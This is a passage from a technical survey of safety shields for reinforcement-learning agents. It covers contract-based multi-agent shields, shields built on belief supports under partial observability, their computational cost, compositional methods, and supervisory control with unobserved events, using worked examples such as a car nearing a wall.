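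Adalat and colleagues compared these contract shields, across six simulated tasks, with separate shields that have to be safe whatever the other agents do. In three tasks, no separate shields existed for the chosen requirement. In the other three, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with separate shields, and nearly as much as a shielded central controller. Adalat and colleagues do not try to allow as many actions as possible, because a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn.

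*Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) extends contracts to liveness objectives by using strategy templates. For example, two robots in a factory both have to keep collecting material from the same cell. If one stayed there forever, the other could never collect any. A program computes a template for the first robot and an assumption that the second keeps leaving the cell. It adds this assumption to the second robot's objective, computes a template for the new objective, and continues until neither template needs a new assumption.

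If Φᵢ is robot i's objective, Aᵢ its assumption about the other robot and Gᵢ its own guarantee, then robot i has to satisfy

Gᵢ and (Aᵢ ⇒ Φᵢ),

where each robot's guarantee implies the other's assumption. The reasoning isn't circular, because each robot must keep its guarantee whether or not its assumption holds. Both assumptions are then true, so both robots meet their objectives. The method finds a contract whenever the robots can succeed by cooperating, and each robot can then choose any strategy from its template. But the robots in this model move in turn and see each other's positions, so the problem at the doorway does not arise.

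### When the shield cannot see the state

A single agent with poor sensors may not know which state it is in. The shield can then track the *belief support*, the set of all states consistent with the actions and observations so far. After each action, it collects every state the action could lead to from the current set and drops those that do not fit the new observation. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

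Belief supports can serve as the states of a safety game. A support is losing if the agent cannot guarantee that it will avoid bad states from there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* defines a shield on this game that allows an action only if every support that could come next is winning. The shield that allows all such actions is the most permissive one, by the same argument as in an ordinary safety game. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves the corresponding result for agents that must reach a target with probability 1, which is that a strategy that ever takes a disallowed action does not win.

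A support can be losing even if every state in it is winning. Suppose a robot has to turn left or right but cannot tell which of two corridors it is in. In one, turning left leads to a stairwell where the robot would fall, and in the other, turning right does. Neither action is safe.

In the car game, braking is safe in every winning state, so a support is winning if all its states are winning. Suppose the car can measure its speed but not its distance, and it started from a standstill at a known distance of d = 10. It accelerates twice, keeps its speed once, and never slips.

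| After | Actual d | Possible d | New speed allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating to speed 1 | 9 | 8 to 9 | 0, 1 or 2 |
| Accelerating to speed 2 | 7 | 5 to 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Keeping speed 2 | 5 | 2 to 5 | 1 |
| Braking to speed 1 | 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 |

The shield has to keep the car safe at the smallest possible distance. It stops the car at d = 4 and never lets it move again, although a car that could see the wall could safely go on. If the road has no slips, no safe policy can bring a car without a sensor any closer, so the car can never earn the reward for coming within two cells of the wall. The shield is the most permissive one possible with the car's observations, but a better sensor would let it allow more actions.

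### The cost of tracking supports

A game with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. For the 44 ordinary states of the car game, the limit is about 17.6 trillion. If the car's speed is always known, the limit falls to 8,188. If its starting position is also known, only unbroken ranges of distances can occur, which leaves at most 264. In general, though, deciding whether a safe policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time.

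*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that removing states from a winning support leaves it winning, so a program can describe a winning region by its largest supports instead of listing them all. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses a method based on logical constraint solving that can stop after finding only part of the winning region. A shield built from that part is safe but may be stricter than the most permissive one.

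*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* uses shields from the same family of methods in six grid tasks. Each shield took at most a few minutes to compute. Over 5,000 training episodes per task, an unshielded agent violated safety in an average of 3,153 episodes, and a shielded agent in none. Giving an unshielded agent its belief support helped it learn but did not prevent violations, because the support describes where the agent may be but not what its next action could lead to.

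Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, divide the state space and compute a shield for each part. In one example, they divide an 8 × 8 grid, which has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) supports, into four quadrants of 16 cells. A move can cover two cells, so each quadrant's model must also include 16 cells from its neighbours, which gives at most 2³² (about 4.3 billion) supports per quadrant. They report shields for environments a hundred times larger than a central method could handle. The combined shield may be less permissive than a central one because the models are conservative at the borders.

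Sometimes the part of the state that the agent cannot see doesn't affect safety. In *Safe Policies for Factored Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2021), Carr, Jansen and colleagues describe a delivery drone that must stay within range of a balloon. The drone doesn't know its location in the city, but it can see its position relative to the balloon. They compute a maximally permissive policy in an ordinary game on this relative position alone. The drone's uncertainty about its location then affects only how well it can plan its deliveries.

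### Events that leave no trace

A shield based on belief supports observes every action the agent takes. In supervisory control, the supervisor may be unable to observe some of the events it controls, and then the events it permits affect what may have happened unobserved.

For example, a machine has a cover and a blade. A supervisor can permit or forbid two events, the cover opening and the blade starting. Starting the blade while the cover is open is dangerous. Once the blade is running, the cover locks.

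If a sensor reports when the cover opens, the supervisor can permit both events at first and forbid starting the blade once the cover is open. Without the sensor, the supervisor cannot observe the cover opening, so it permits the same events before and after.

- If it permits only opening the cover, the blade never starts.
- If it permits only starting the blade, the cover is still closed when the blade starts.
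- If it permits both, the cover may open unnoticed and the blade may then start.

The first two supervisors are each safe and maximal, but their union is unsafe. Ehlers and colleagues' repair, which makes each controller stricter after histories it could not have produced, does not help here, because a supervisor that cannot see whether the cover is open has to make the same decision in both cases.

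The problem is the same as at the doorway. Each permission is safe only if the other is absent, and the supervisor's observations don't let it withdraw one after the plant has used the other.

A designer can still enlarge any safe supervisor to a maximal one. The argument for saturated shields applies here too, because any violation depends on only finitely many of the supervisor's decisions.

If the supervisor sees every event it can forbid, a most permissive supervisor exists again. Any event it misses is then uncontrollable and can happen whatever the supervisor permits. The set of possible states after a given sequence of observations is therefore the same for every supervisor, and the game on belief supports applies.

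Both difficulties arise when several agents each see something different. Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method requires all agents to have the same safety-relevant information. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) remove this requirement because most real tasks do not meet it. Their later work on learned shields describes the available method as "best-effort". This method encodes the safety constraints as a logical formula and uses a solver to search for suitable individual shields.
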